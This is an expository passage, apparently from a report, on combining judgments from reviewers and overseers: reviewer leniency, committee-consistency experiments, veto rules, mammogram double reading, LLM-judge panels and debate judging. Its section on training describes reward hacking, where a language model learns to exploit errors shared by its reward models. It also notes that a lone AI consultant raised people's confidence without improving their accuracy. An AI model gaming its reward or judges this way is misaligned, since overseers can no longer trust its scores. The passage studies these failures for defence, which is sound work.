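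Three shared papers are too few to justify that correction. Cortes and Lawrence estimated from about 6,000 scores that quality has a variance of 1.28, leniency 0.24 and the remainder 1.27. Leniency therefore accounts for only about 9% of the variation in scores. Two reviewers typically differ in leniency by about 0.7 points, but the remainders alone would typically produce a gap of 0.9 points over three shared papers. The best estimate shrinks the observed gap, much as a panel should shrink a short track record. With n shared papers, we multiply the gap by

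0.48 / (0.48 + 2.54/n)

where 0.48 and 2.54 are twice the variances of leniency and the remainder. For three papers this is 0.36, so the estimated gap is 0.7 points instead of 2, and Y stays ahead by 6.6 to 6.4. A and C would need six shared papers with the same average gap before X overtook Y.

Most NeurIPS reviewers had only four papers each. The full model helps by comparing each reviewer with everyone else who read the same papers. But even if the quality of every paper were known, estimating a reviewer's leniency from four scores would leave an error variance of 1.27/4 = 0.32, more than the 0.24 variance in leniency between reviewers. And if two groups of reviewers share no papers, we can't tell from the scores whether one group is strict or just received weak papers.

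*Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) describes more flexible corrections, including some that also account for reviewers who stretch or compress the scale and others that use only the order in which each reviewer ranks papers. In a simulation with three papers per reviewer, *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) found that rescaling each reviewer's scores to the same average and spread reduced errors significantly. Rescaling improves real scores less. In *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (2025), Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues examined a 2023 neuroscience conference where two reviewers' scores for the same abstract had a correlation of only 0.16. Four common ways of rescaling all left it below 0.19. If leniency is as small a part of the variation there as at NeurIPS, removing it can't improve agreement much more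 than this.

Leniency can matter more in other tasks. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) fitted the same model to ratings of how good reviews were. The variance in leniency was 0.78 times the variance in quality when authors rated the reviews and about 0.45 times when others did, compared with 0.19 times for the 2014 papers.

### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence also ran an experiment to find out how much decisions depended on the choice of reviewers. They picked 170 papers at random, split the reviewers randomly into two groups, and had each group review all of these papers independently. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the committees decided as follows:

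| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The two committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5% (2 × 0.25 × 0.75).

In 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers. They report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% for random decisions. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their reviews. Among the remaining papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

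The two committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and most of their agreement was on papers that both rejected. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, so rerunning the review with different reviewers would have changed about half of the accepted list. The 2014 estimate is rough because it is based on only about 40 accepted papers per committee, but the larger experiment gave almost the same result.

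Agreement was even lower on which papers were best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only three in common. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviews 52 published experiments and concludes that peer review is better at rejecting unacceptable work than at ranking good work. A panel that scores AI outputs may likewise be more reliable at rejecting bad ones than at choosing the best of several good ones.

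Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers in charge of the disputed papers what had happened. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer called the paper borderline. In another 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so a unanimous decision by one panel doesn't guarantee that another would agree.

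Newer estimates are similar. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to simulate pairs of committees for 2017 to 2025. The paired committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend, though the method somewhat overstated agreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment. Decisions are fragile partly because many scores fall close to the cut-off. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates that about 30% of ICLR's 2026 decisions would have changed if one randomly chosen reviewer had moved their score by a single step on the rating scale.

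### The half that reviewers don't share

Removing reviewers' leniency from the scores leaves two parts, paper quality and a remainder, with almost equal variances of 1.28 and 1.27. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that about half of the variation in corrected scores is subjective, meaning it comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share.

The "subjective" remainder includes taste, careless reading and special expertise, and the model can't separate them. Boudreau argues that disagreement among experts need not be noise or bias, because people with narrow specialties notice different things in the same paper. Lack of information can't fully explain the disagreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that when co-authors ranked their own joint papers, they disagreed about a third of the time, although they presumably knew the work better than any reviewer.

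Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces the remainder. With three reviewers per committee, the model predicts a correlation between the two committees' average scores of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75. The actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55, so the model seems to overestimate how much averaging helps. Reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers, which may have moved their scores closer together and further from the other committee's.

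### What a reviewer's confidence is worth

Many conferences also ask reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolute certainty). According to figures in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026), reviewers gave a confidence of 4 or 5 in 61% of ICLR reviews in 2025.

Reviewers' confidence scores are related to the length and content of their reviews. In *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025) analyzed about 34,000 reviews. Those with a confidence score of 1 averaged 239 words, and those with a score of 5 averaged 511. Unsure reviewers commented more on whether the paper was clear, while confident ones commented more on whether its methods were sound. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that confidence scores are reliable, but it shows only that the confidence reviewers report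 matches how they write.

Confident reviewers also give slightly lower scores, perhaps because it is easier to be sure of a flaw than of a merit. Zahorodnii and colleagues found a correlation of −0.115 between confidence and score in 14,359 reviews for ICLR 2023. Wu and colleagues found that a paper's odds of acceptance fell by about 11% with each extra point of confidence. Weighting scores by confidence would therefore tilt decisions slightly towards rejection.

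Some evidence suggests that confident reviewers judge papers better. At ICLR 2023, the correlation between two reviewers' scores rose from 0.24 at confidence 2 to 0.49 at confidence 5. If the correlation is r, the variance of what the reviewers don't share is (1−r)/r times the variance of quality, which gives 3.2 at confidence 2 and 1.0 at confidence 5. The best weights for independent scores are inversely proportional to this variance, so the most confident reviewers should count about three times as much as those at confidence 2. However, only 10% of reviewers claimed the highest confidence. Some papers may also be easier to judge, which would make reviewers both more confident and more likely to agree.

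The NeurIPS data support this second explanation. Two committees' average confidence scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.39, so confidence depends partly on the paper. Among accepted papers, average confidence also predicted later citations better than the quality score did, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.05. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations. These results don't show whether a confident reviewer judges a given paper better than an unsure colleague.

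A conference could instead give more weight to reviewers whose scores are usually close to the average. At the neuroscience conference, where abstracts had about nine reviews each, this weighting reduced the squared error from 0.055 to 0.046, but in simulations with three reviews per paper, it did worse than a plain average. It would also reward reviewers for guessing the other reviewers' scores.

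### AI reviewers

A language model can score hundreds of papers, so a conference can measure its leniency far more precisely than a person's. Models differ widely in leniency. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B scored ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points higher than human reviewers did, and GPT-5.4 scored them 0.54 points lower. Such differences are easy to correct by subtraction.

Subtraction can't help if a model gives nearly every paper the same score. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) compared human reviewers with two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, which read only the text.

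| Papers | Human average | Averages of the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rejections | 3.4 | 7.0 to 7.2 |
| Borderline | 5.4 | 7.0 to 7.2 |
| Clear acceptances | 6.8 | 7.0 to 7.2 |

Some models' scores may only need to be stretched over a wider scale. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT-5 gave ICLR papers 6.8 on average, compared with 4.3 from people. GPT-5 scored accepted papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones, while the gap in people's scores was 1.53 points. But GPT-5's scores were only about half as spread out as people's, so stretching them might make up most of the difference. Llama and Qwen models barely separated accepted papers from rejected ones, so stretching their scores would mostly magnify noise.

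AI reviewers tend to agree with one another. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores. Yet on 8,015 ICLR papers that had both human and AI reviews, an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. Most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, which would explain part of the gap. Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as correctness, since two committees that accepted papers for the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly.

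Stated confidence is even less useful from AI reviewers than from people. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that stated confidence was about 4 in reviews written entirely by language models, whatever the rating.

### Whose standard counts

A score can also mean different things in different fields. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, examined 50,289 ICLR papers. Among papers with an average score near 5.0, the conference accepted 53% in the five most favored topics and 7% in the five least favored. The typical gap between two topics at that score was much smaller, about 6 percentage points in 2026. Either the fields use the scale differently or the people making decisions know something that the scores don't reflect. It is hard to distinguish these explanations with the leniency model because the topics share only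 some reviewers.

Fields may be entitled to different standards, and Xu and colleagues partly agree. If so, subtracting leniency from scores may remove a standard that a strict reviewer holds for good reasons.

Reviewers can also weigh the same qualities differently, a problem that *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) calls commensuration bias. Suppose reviewers A and B agree exactly on how sound and how novel two papers are, but A's overall score is 70% soundness and 30% novelty, while B's is 30% soundness and 70% novelty.

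| Paper | Soundness | Novelty | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Y | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

Y has the higher average, 7.0 to 6.5. If a third reviewer with A's priorities joins, X wins, 6.83 to 6.73. Neither A nor B has made a mistake, and correcting for leniency can't determine which paper is better, so whoever picks the reviewers decides. Choosing an aggregation rule also means choosing whose priorities prevail. If A rejects a code change for its style while B and C care only that it works, a majority vote enforces B and C's standard, and letting one objection block the change enforces A's.

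A conference could write its standard down. Cortes and Lawrence propose separate scores for clarity, rigor, significance and originality, which the conference would combine by a formula agreed in advance. With equal weights for soundness and novelty, Y would beat X whichever of these reviewers read them. The conference would still be choosing a standard, but openly. Xu and colleagues want each research area to publish its own criteria. They add that shared wording doesn't make scores comparable, so conferences might also have reviewers from different areas score some of the same papers.

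However, much of the disagreement remains even with written criteria. NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 had a description of what each score meant, and half of the variation was still subjective. The conference also asked them whether a paper might have a major impact. The two committees' answers had a correlation of only 0.27, lower than for overall quality, though a choice between two options also gives less information than a ten-point scale. ICLR collects separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, but Xu and colleagues found that the differences between topics remained after they accounted for the available scores.

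Criteria probably help more with questions of fact than of importance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts judged comments from reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a comment was correct, but only 60% on how significant it was. Part of the gap arises because they rated significance on three levels and correctness on two. One measure that allows for chance agreement still shows a large difference (0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance), while another, Cohen's kappa, shows almost none (0.28 and 0.31).

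Cortes and Lawrence would not try to remove the subjective part entirely. They expect committees to make mistakes anyway, and prefer mistakes that vary between committees, because a mistake that every committee shares would shut out the same kind of paper every time.

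## When one objection should decide

Most of the rules so far are designed to be right as often as possible, which treats a missed flaw and a false alarm as equally bad, but one is usually worse than the other. If a flawed code change could delete customers' data and a false alarm takes a reviewer ten minutes to check, the panel should block many changes that are probably fine, and one objection may be enough to block a change.

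### Turning costs into a threshold

Suppose the panel puts the probability of a flaw at p. Accepting the change then costs, on average, p times the cost of a miss. Blocking it costs (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Blocking is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and to 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad. The same formula gives the first section's 25% threshold for reporting bugs. Counting the hour of checking, a false alarm in that example wasted three hours, and reporting a real bug saved nine.

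In the running example, recalibrating A's confidence lowered the probability of a flaw to 45%, so the panel leans towards "acceptable". If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should still block the change, because the threshold for blocking is then only 10%. But with a base rate of 10% instead of 50%, the probability of a flaw was only 8%, so the panel should accept the change. When the threshold is this low, overseers need to be able to tell a 5% probability from a 15% one, and a panel needs a long track record to know whether they can.

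Sometimes nobody can quantify the harm of rejecting a good output or accepting a flawed one. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead cap the share of good outputs that may be rejected, for instance at 5%, and try to catch as many flawed ones as possible within that limit.

### Counting objections

Many panels collect only verdicts, so they have no probability to compare with a threshold. They can instead choose a veto threshold, which is the number of objections that blocks an output regardless of the other verdicts.

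Suppose five independent overseers each flag 50% of flawed outputs and 5% of good ones. Each objection multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each vote to accept multiplies them by 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53. The last column below assumes that 10% of outputs are flawed.

| Objections needed to block | Flawed outputs blocked | Good outputs blocked | Probability of a flaw with exactly this many objections |
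|---|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 23% | 8% |
| Two | 81% | 2.3% | 62% |
| Three (a majority) | 50% | 0.1% | 97% |

The majority rule accepts outputs with two objections, although most of these are flawed. In 1,000 outputs, 100 of them flawed, lowering the threshold from three objections to two catches 31 more flawed outputs and adds 19 false alarms. Lowering it again to one catches another 16 but adds 183 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least twelve times as bad as a false alarm.

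A lone objection is stronger evidence on a small panel, because fewer overseers contradict it. With three such overseers, it leaves a 24% chance of a flaw, so A's objection alone should block the change if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. With fifteen, letting one objection decide would block 54% of the good outputs. Requiring four objections would block 98% of the flawed outputs and only 0.5% of the good ones. Requiring a majority would catch only half of the flaws, because each overseer is as likely to miss a flaw as to see it.

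These figures assume independent errors, but Kohli's nine LLM judges were worth only about two independent votes. Suppose half of the flaws are obvious and half are subtle, and each overseer catches 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Suppose also that 8% of good outputs look suspicious, and that each overseer flags 40% of those and 2% of the other good outputs. Each overseer is as accurate as before, but their errors on flawed outputs now correlate at 0.36.

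| Objections needed to block | Flawed outputs blocked | Good outputs blocked | Probability of a flaw with exactly this many objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 84% | 16% | 18% |
| Two | 63% | 5.7% | 31% |
| Three (a majority) | 50% | 2.5% | 43% |

When overseers share errors, three objections are much weaker evidence of a flaw than when overseers err independently, because all three may have misread the same harmless feature. A lone objection is stronger evidence, since the other four overseers may all have missed the same subtle flaw. If missing a flaw is nine times as bad as a false alarm, one objection should be enough to block, whereas with independent overseers it took two. Even the strictest rule lets 16% of flaws through when errors are shared, compared with 3% when they are independent.

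### Mammograms with several readers

Breast cancer screening has used such rules for decades, and later diagnoses show who was right. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) compared three rules using random groups drawn from 101 American radiologists, who had each read mammograms from a test set of 182. The majority rule recalls a woman for further tests if most of the group would. The quorum rule recalls her if the share of readers in favor reaches a set level, which should lie between the readers' average false-alarm rate and their average sensitivity. The weighted quorum also gives each reader a log-odds weight based on past accuracy.

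Single radiologists caught 76.2% of the cancers and flagged 33.6% of the healthy women. Groups of five with a low quorum caught 86.1% of the cancers at about the same false-alarm rate. With a higher quorum, they caught about as many cancers as a single radiologist but flagged only 22.6% of the healthy women. All three rules beat the best radiologist in the group. The weighted quorum was the most accurate overall, narrowly ahead of the simple quorum, and the gains leveled off at about nine radiologists.

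A simple majority of five independent readers with these individual rates would have done better still, catching 91% of the cancers and flagging 21% of the healthy women. Under all three rules, the real groups also both caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than individual readers, but their gains were smaller, presumably because some tumors are hard for everybody to see.

Screening programs usually have two readers, so they need a rule for when the readers disagree. In Norway, the two readers discuss every mammogram that either has marked as anything but normal, then decide whether to recall the woman. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women there. Only one of the two readers had marked 697 (23%) of the 3,024 cancers that screening found, so a rule that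 required both readers to object would have missed those 697.

Letting every objection decide would have more than doubled the recall rate, though, from 4.1% to 10.3%, by adding the 30,242 women whom the readers dismissed after discussion. Of those women, 117 developed a cancer before the next screening, and the next screening found cancer in another 277.

In one part of the Netherlands, an objection from either reader was enough for a recall. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screenings there in which neither reader knew the other's opinion. Objections raised only by the second reader led to 612 extra recalls, which found 82 cancers.

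For each group of disputed cases, we can work out how many false alarms it takes to find one more cancer. Recalling the women in that group is worthwhile if missing one cancer is worse than recalling that many women unnecessarily.

| Extra women to recall | Number | Cancers | False alarms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: only the second reader objected | 612 | 82 | 6 |
| Norway: one reader objected, and the discussion upheld it | 8,810 | 697 | 12 |
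| Norway: the discussion dismissed the objection | 30,242 | 394 | 76 |

The last row is rough because some of those cancers may not have been visible at the time, and not every woman came back for the next screening. Still, the Norwegian discussions clearly separated strong objections from weak ones, even if a reader who was right sometimes gave way. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) describes similar sorting in a British unit, where discussion led to the recall of 312 of 815 women with disputed mammograms and found 40 cancers.

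The Dutch readers didn't need discussion because they objected so rarely. They recalled only 3.6% of the women, even though one reader's objection was enough for a recall. In Norway, a score of 2 out of 5, which means "probably benign", is enough to start a discussion. A sensible veto threshold therefore depends on what overseers mean by an objection. If overseers learn that one objection is enough to block a decision, they may also object less readily, and then the old error rates no longer apply.

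The value of catching a flaw can also differ between disputed and undisputed cases. The Norwegian cancers that only one reader marked were smaller (median diameter 11 mm, compared with 14 mm), and fewer had spread to the lymph nodes. Coolen and colleagues note that some small, slow-growing cancers would never have harmed the patient. Missing one of these does less harm than missing an average cancer, which weakens the case for acting on every lone objection.

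An earlier Dutch comparison shows that the choice of rule hardly matters when readers aren't independent. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) covered 106,093 screenings in which the second reader could see the first one's opinion, although the readers tried not to look. Discussing disagreements led to 1,448 referrals and a sensitivity of 68.6%. Referring every woman whom either reader had flagged would have added only 25 referrals and raised sensitivity to 68.8%.

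Adding different kinds of readers helped more. Two radiographers, the staff who take the images, also read every mammogram without knowing the radiologists' verdicts. They flagged 713 women whom the radiologists had cleared, and 64 of those women had cancer. Acting on every objection from the four readers would have raised sensitivity to 76.9%, with about ten false alarms for each additional cancer found.

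### Vetoes among LLM judges

A veto suits LLM judges that are too agreeable. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Beyond Consensus* (2025), had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students and then judge one another's feedback. People had checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The paper counts valid feedback as positive, so it calls the second figure the true negative rate, while this report calls it the judges' sensitivity.

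A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four of the 14 judges block a piece of feedback raised this to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

The paper's main result is about a different quantity, the share of a model's feedback that is valid. Developers need to know this share to decide whether to switch to a new model. The table shows each method's largest error in estimating it.

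| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote, before repairing the data | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing the data | 4.8 points |
| Veto by four judges | 2.8 points |
| Regression on human labels | 1.2 points |

An estimate can be this accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, the veto would miss 52 of them and reject 42 valid pieces. These mistakes nearly cancel, so the panel would estimate that 93.5% of the feedback is valid when the true share is 92.5%. But the veto would be a poor filter, because 42 of the 65 pieces it blocked would be valid.

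The regression goes further in the same direction. It assumes that each judge accepts fixed shares of valid and invalid feedback, so that

share accepted = share valid × acceptance rate for valid feedback + share invalid × acceptance rate for invalid feedback

The regression uses human labels for a few models to estimate the judges' acceptance rates, and the formula then gives the share of valid feedback for a new model. With labels for five models, the largest error averaged 1.2 points. With labels for one, the regression was only as accurate as the veto, and with none it was off by 15.8 points. The method can't show whether a particular piece of feedback is right.

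No veto threshold would have eliminated the panel's errors. Even a rule that blocked feedback on one objection would have let through about 26% of the invalid feedback, because all 14 judges unanimously accepted it. That rule could have blocked up to 42% of the valid feedback, since the judges unanimously accepted only 58% of it. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

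Part of the veto's advantage came from how the two rules handled missing or unreadable replies, which occurred in 9.7% of cases. These replies counted against the feedback under the majority rule, which required eight judges to accept, but they did little harm under the veto, which counted only explicit objections.

Outvoted LLM judges are often right to object. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 27 cases in which a panel of three judges ruled for or against a claim although the evidence conflicted. In 13 of them, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to take a side. In the other 14, all three made the same mistake. *JuryProbe* (2026) points out that no rule based on disagreement can detect a false claim that every judge accepts.

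For code, *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) proposes the strictest veto, accepting an AI-written database query only if every model on a review panel approves it. The reason is that a wrong query can silently corrupt an analysis, while a person can still rescue a good query that the panel rejects. In tests with panels of one to six models, small panels of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries and still passed many good ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were on the panel.

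A veto would probably harm a panel that is already too strict. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes seven LLM judges of code, most of them strict. The panel rejected 7.5% of the correct programs when the vote was not close and 33.7% when it was. In close votes, it also accepted 53.6% of the incorrect programs. If fewer objections were enough to reject a program, the panel would reject even more of the correct ones, which made up about 80% of the programs. Before choosing a veto threshold, a developer should measure both kinds of error on a sample with known answers.

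### Checking the objection itself

Others can check an objection that names a specific error, whereas a vote to reject may be only a hunch. Nie and colleagues built a system around this difference. One component searches an AI-written solution for possible errors, first in the whole text and then in smaller and smaller parts. Another checks each suspected error several times and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects the solution if it confirms even one such error.

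Such a strict rule is practical because each objection is checked first. A search that looks everywhere will raise many false objections, and acting on them unchecked would reject nearly everything. Checking one suspected error is also easier than judging a whole solution. On research-level problems, the same model scored 0.90 for discrimination when judging specific errors and 0.68 when judging entire solutions.

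Nie and colleagues compared their system with a vote among repeated judgments by the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They chose a fairly weak model to imitate problems that are too hard for the judge. Each method could reject at most 5% of the valid solutions.

| Mathematics problems | Invalid solutions caught by voting | Caught by one confirmed error | Same, with a specially trained checker |
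|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| H2V | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Adding votes stopped improving the voting results before the gap closed. The researchers chose each method's cut-off using the known answers, so a panel that had to set its cut-off in advance would probably exceed the 5% cap on some problems.

The difference matters most when good outputs are rare. For each valid solution they find, human experts have to read, on average,

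1 + (invalid solutions that pass / valid solutions that pass)

If one solution in 100 is valid and the three Putnam100 results carry over, the counts are 65 solutions with voting, 32 with the new system and 12 with the trained checker. The system also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that the researchers gave it.

In the running example, if A objects that a certain input makes the program crash, B and C can test that input. If the program crashes, their earlier votes no longer matter, and if it doesn't, A has no grounds for a veto.

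### The lone supporter

When rejecting something good is the worse mistake, the same formula applies in reverse, and one supporter may be enough to accept it. Nie and colleagues mention a voting rule that rejects a solution only if every judgment goes against it.

Research funding is the best-known case. If a breakthrough would be worth twenty times its grant, a proposal is worth funding when its chance of success is above 5%, provided there is no better use for the money. Yet most agencies average the reviewers' scores and fund the highest-scoring proposals first. Wu (2023), in *Risk and Reward in Peer Review*, notes that the cut-off is usually close to the best possible score, so one very negative review can prevent funding for a proposal that everybody else liked. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, cite an estimate by Jerrim and de Vries that a single negative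 review lowers a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%. Averaging thus unintentionally gives each reviewer something close to a veto.

Some funders therefore give each reviewer a wildcard, or golden ticket, which funds one proposal per call whatever the rest of the panel thinks. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) reports that the Danish Villum foundation and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation use them in at least some calls. Reviewers can use the card before they know their colleagues' opinions, which protects their judgment from the group's influence, but they may use it on a proposal that would have been funded anyway. They can avoid this by waiting until the panel has met, but they may lose the courage to use the card if they hear that everyone else dislikes the proposal.

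A reviewer who has only one card won't use it on a proposal they only mildly prefer, so using it shows strong support. A panel could limit vetoes for the same reason, but a reviewer who had used all of theirs could not block a proposal with a dangerous flaw.

Nobody knows yet whether wildcards help funders choose better research. Feliciani explains that so few proposals win funding solely because of a wildcard that it will take many years to collect enough to tell.

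Scientists seem to like disputed proposals. Carson and colleagues asked 313 biomedical researchers with grants from the US National Institutes of Health to rank proposals with invented review scores. Among proposals with the same average score, the researchers preferred those on which reviewers disagreed more. They would give up 0.1 points of the average, on a nine-point scale, for one extra point of variance. This preference was stronger for proposals close to a researcher's own field. But the researchers did not particularly favor proposals that split reviewers into two camps. In a second experiment, other scientists tended to drop the disputed proposals first when the experimenters cut the budget.

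A preference for disputed proposals doesn't show that they turn out better. In *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) studied 227 biomedical applications that won funding between 1999 and 2006. Proposals with better average scores later received more citations. Disagreement among reviewers made no difference to the average number of citations or the chance of an unusually large success.

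However, the sample could hardly test the case for wildcards. Only 11% of applications won funding, so a proposal with one enthusiast and many skeptics had almost no chance of entering the data. When reviewers disagreed about a funded proposal, it was usually because one had given it a poor score. The result therefore suggests that overruling a lone critic was neither especially risky nor especially rewarding, but it doesn't show what happens when an agency backs a lone supporter.

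### Training against the most pessimistic judge

Vetoes are also useful when an AI system learns from its judges' scores. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The language model learns to produce high-scoring answers, including some that score high only because the reward model overrates them. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization.

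Averaging several reward models offers limited protection. Suppose a sound answer gets 5.5 from each of three reward models, and a bad answer gets 4, 10 and 4 because it exploits an error in the second. The bad answer has the higher average, 6.0 to 5.5. Taking the lowest score reverses the order, 5.5 to 4. The rule is

reward = the minimum of R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ

where Rᵢ is the score from reward model i. It works as a veto, and it protects against a bad answer as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate that answer.

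In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested the rule of taking the minimum score with five small reward models, using a much larger one in place of human judges. In one experiment, they generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the best combined score. Taking the minimum prevented overoptimization completely. Averaging did not when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, as is common with human labels. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, taking the minimum reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

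The same year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?*, found that the minimum performed worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. The last also penalizes disagreement, but less harshly, and one unusually low score can't decide the result alone. They also point out that the minimum is meaningless unless the reward models use the same scale, since the model that habitually gives the lowest scores would otherwise decide every case.

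Eisenstein and colleagues found that no way of combining the scores removed the errors that all the reward models shared. Models trained to summarize accurately wrote summaries that were too short, and models trained to be helpful overused the same formulaic layouts. Ensembles did better when their members differed from the start of training than when they differed only in the last stage.

Later results are mixed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trained systems to do well under the worst reward compatible with what the developer knows, and reports better worst-case performance and more stable training than earlier methods. But *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), which rewarded language models for answers that were both correct and brief, found that performance collapsed when it used the minimum of the rewards, just as it did with a simple sum.

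Shared errors are especially dangerous in training because the language model is rewarded for exploiting them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect such errors from the judges' scores alone. If every judge adds two points for a confident tone, the scores look the same as if confident answers were two points better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality, such as a pass-or-fail test. They also show that the limit on how much the winning answer's score can overstate its quality rises slowly with the number of candidate answers.

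Unlike a reviewer of code changes, a training run can also skip a disputed answer, because it has thousands of others to learn from. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) gave more weight to confident judges and discarded the answers on which the judges disagreed most. Models trained this way outperformed those trained with any one judge, on tests of both medical and scientific questions. A plain average of the judges' scores had done no better than the best single judge.

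## Discussion before the vote and escalation of disputed cases

The rules so far treat verdicts as final and apply a formula to them. When panel members disagree, they can instead discuss the case before voting or pass it to someone better placed to judge it.

Discussion helps most when one member has evidence the others lack, such as a failing test that only A has run. It can also separate strong objections from weak ones, as in Norwegian breast screening.

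But discussion also destroys the independence of the overseers' judgments. Suppose three independent overseers are each right 70% of the time, and anyone who is outvoted adopts the majority's verdict during discussion. The panel is still right 78% of the time, but it is now always unanimous. Without discussion, unanimous panels would be right 93% of the time and divided ones 70%, but after discussion nobody can tell which panels were originally divided. If the overseers instead follow whoever speaks first, the panel is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single overseer. A simple precaution is to record everyone's verdict and confidence before the discussion starts.

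### Panels that judged debates between AI systems

Carro and colleagues tested voting and discussion with 507 people and with panels of LLM judges. In the main set-up, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a little-known scientific or technological development for three rounds, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. For example, one argued that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, while the other argued that it only funded research into them and then gave up. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after reading the debate.

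Reading a debate raised the accuracy of people judging alone from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI consultant argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not improve, but people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

| Human judges | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote, groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
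| Individuals who then talked to other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Individuals who then talked to two LLMs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the gains in the first two rows were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Carro and colleagues simulated these votes by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups and calculating how each group would have voted. The final advantage of the weighted vote over the plain one was two groups out of 72.

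Most of the improvement also came from the debate rather than the voting. Individual judgments after the debate were right 61.3% of the time in a pool of people from the same experiments, so a plain vote was hardly more accurate than one person. The table can't show that voting beats discussion, because the voting rows give the accuracy of groups and the discussion rows give the accuracy of individuals.

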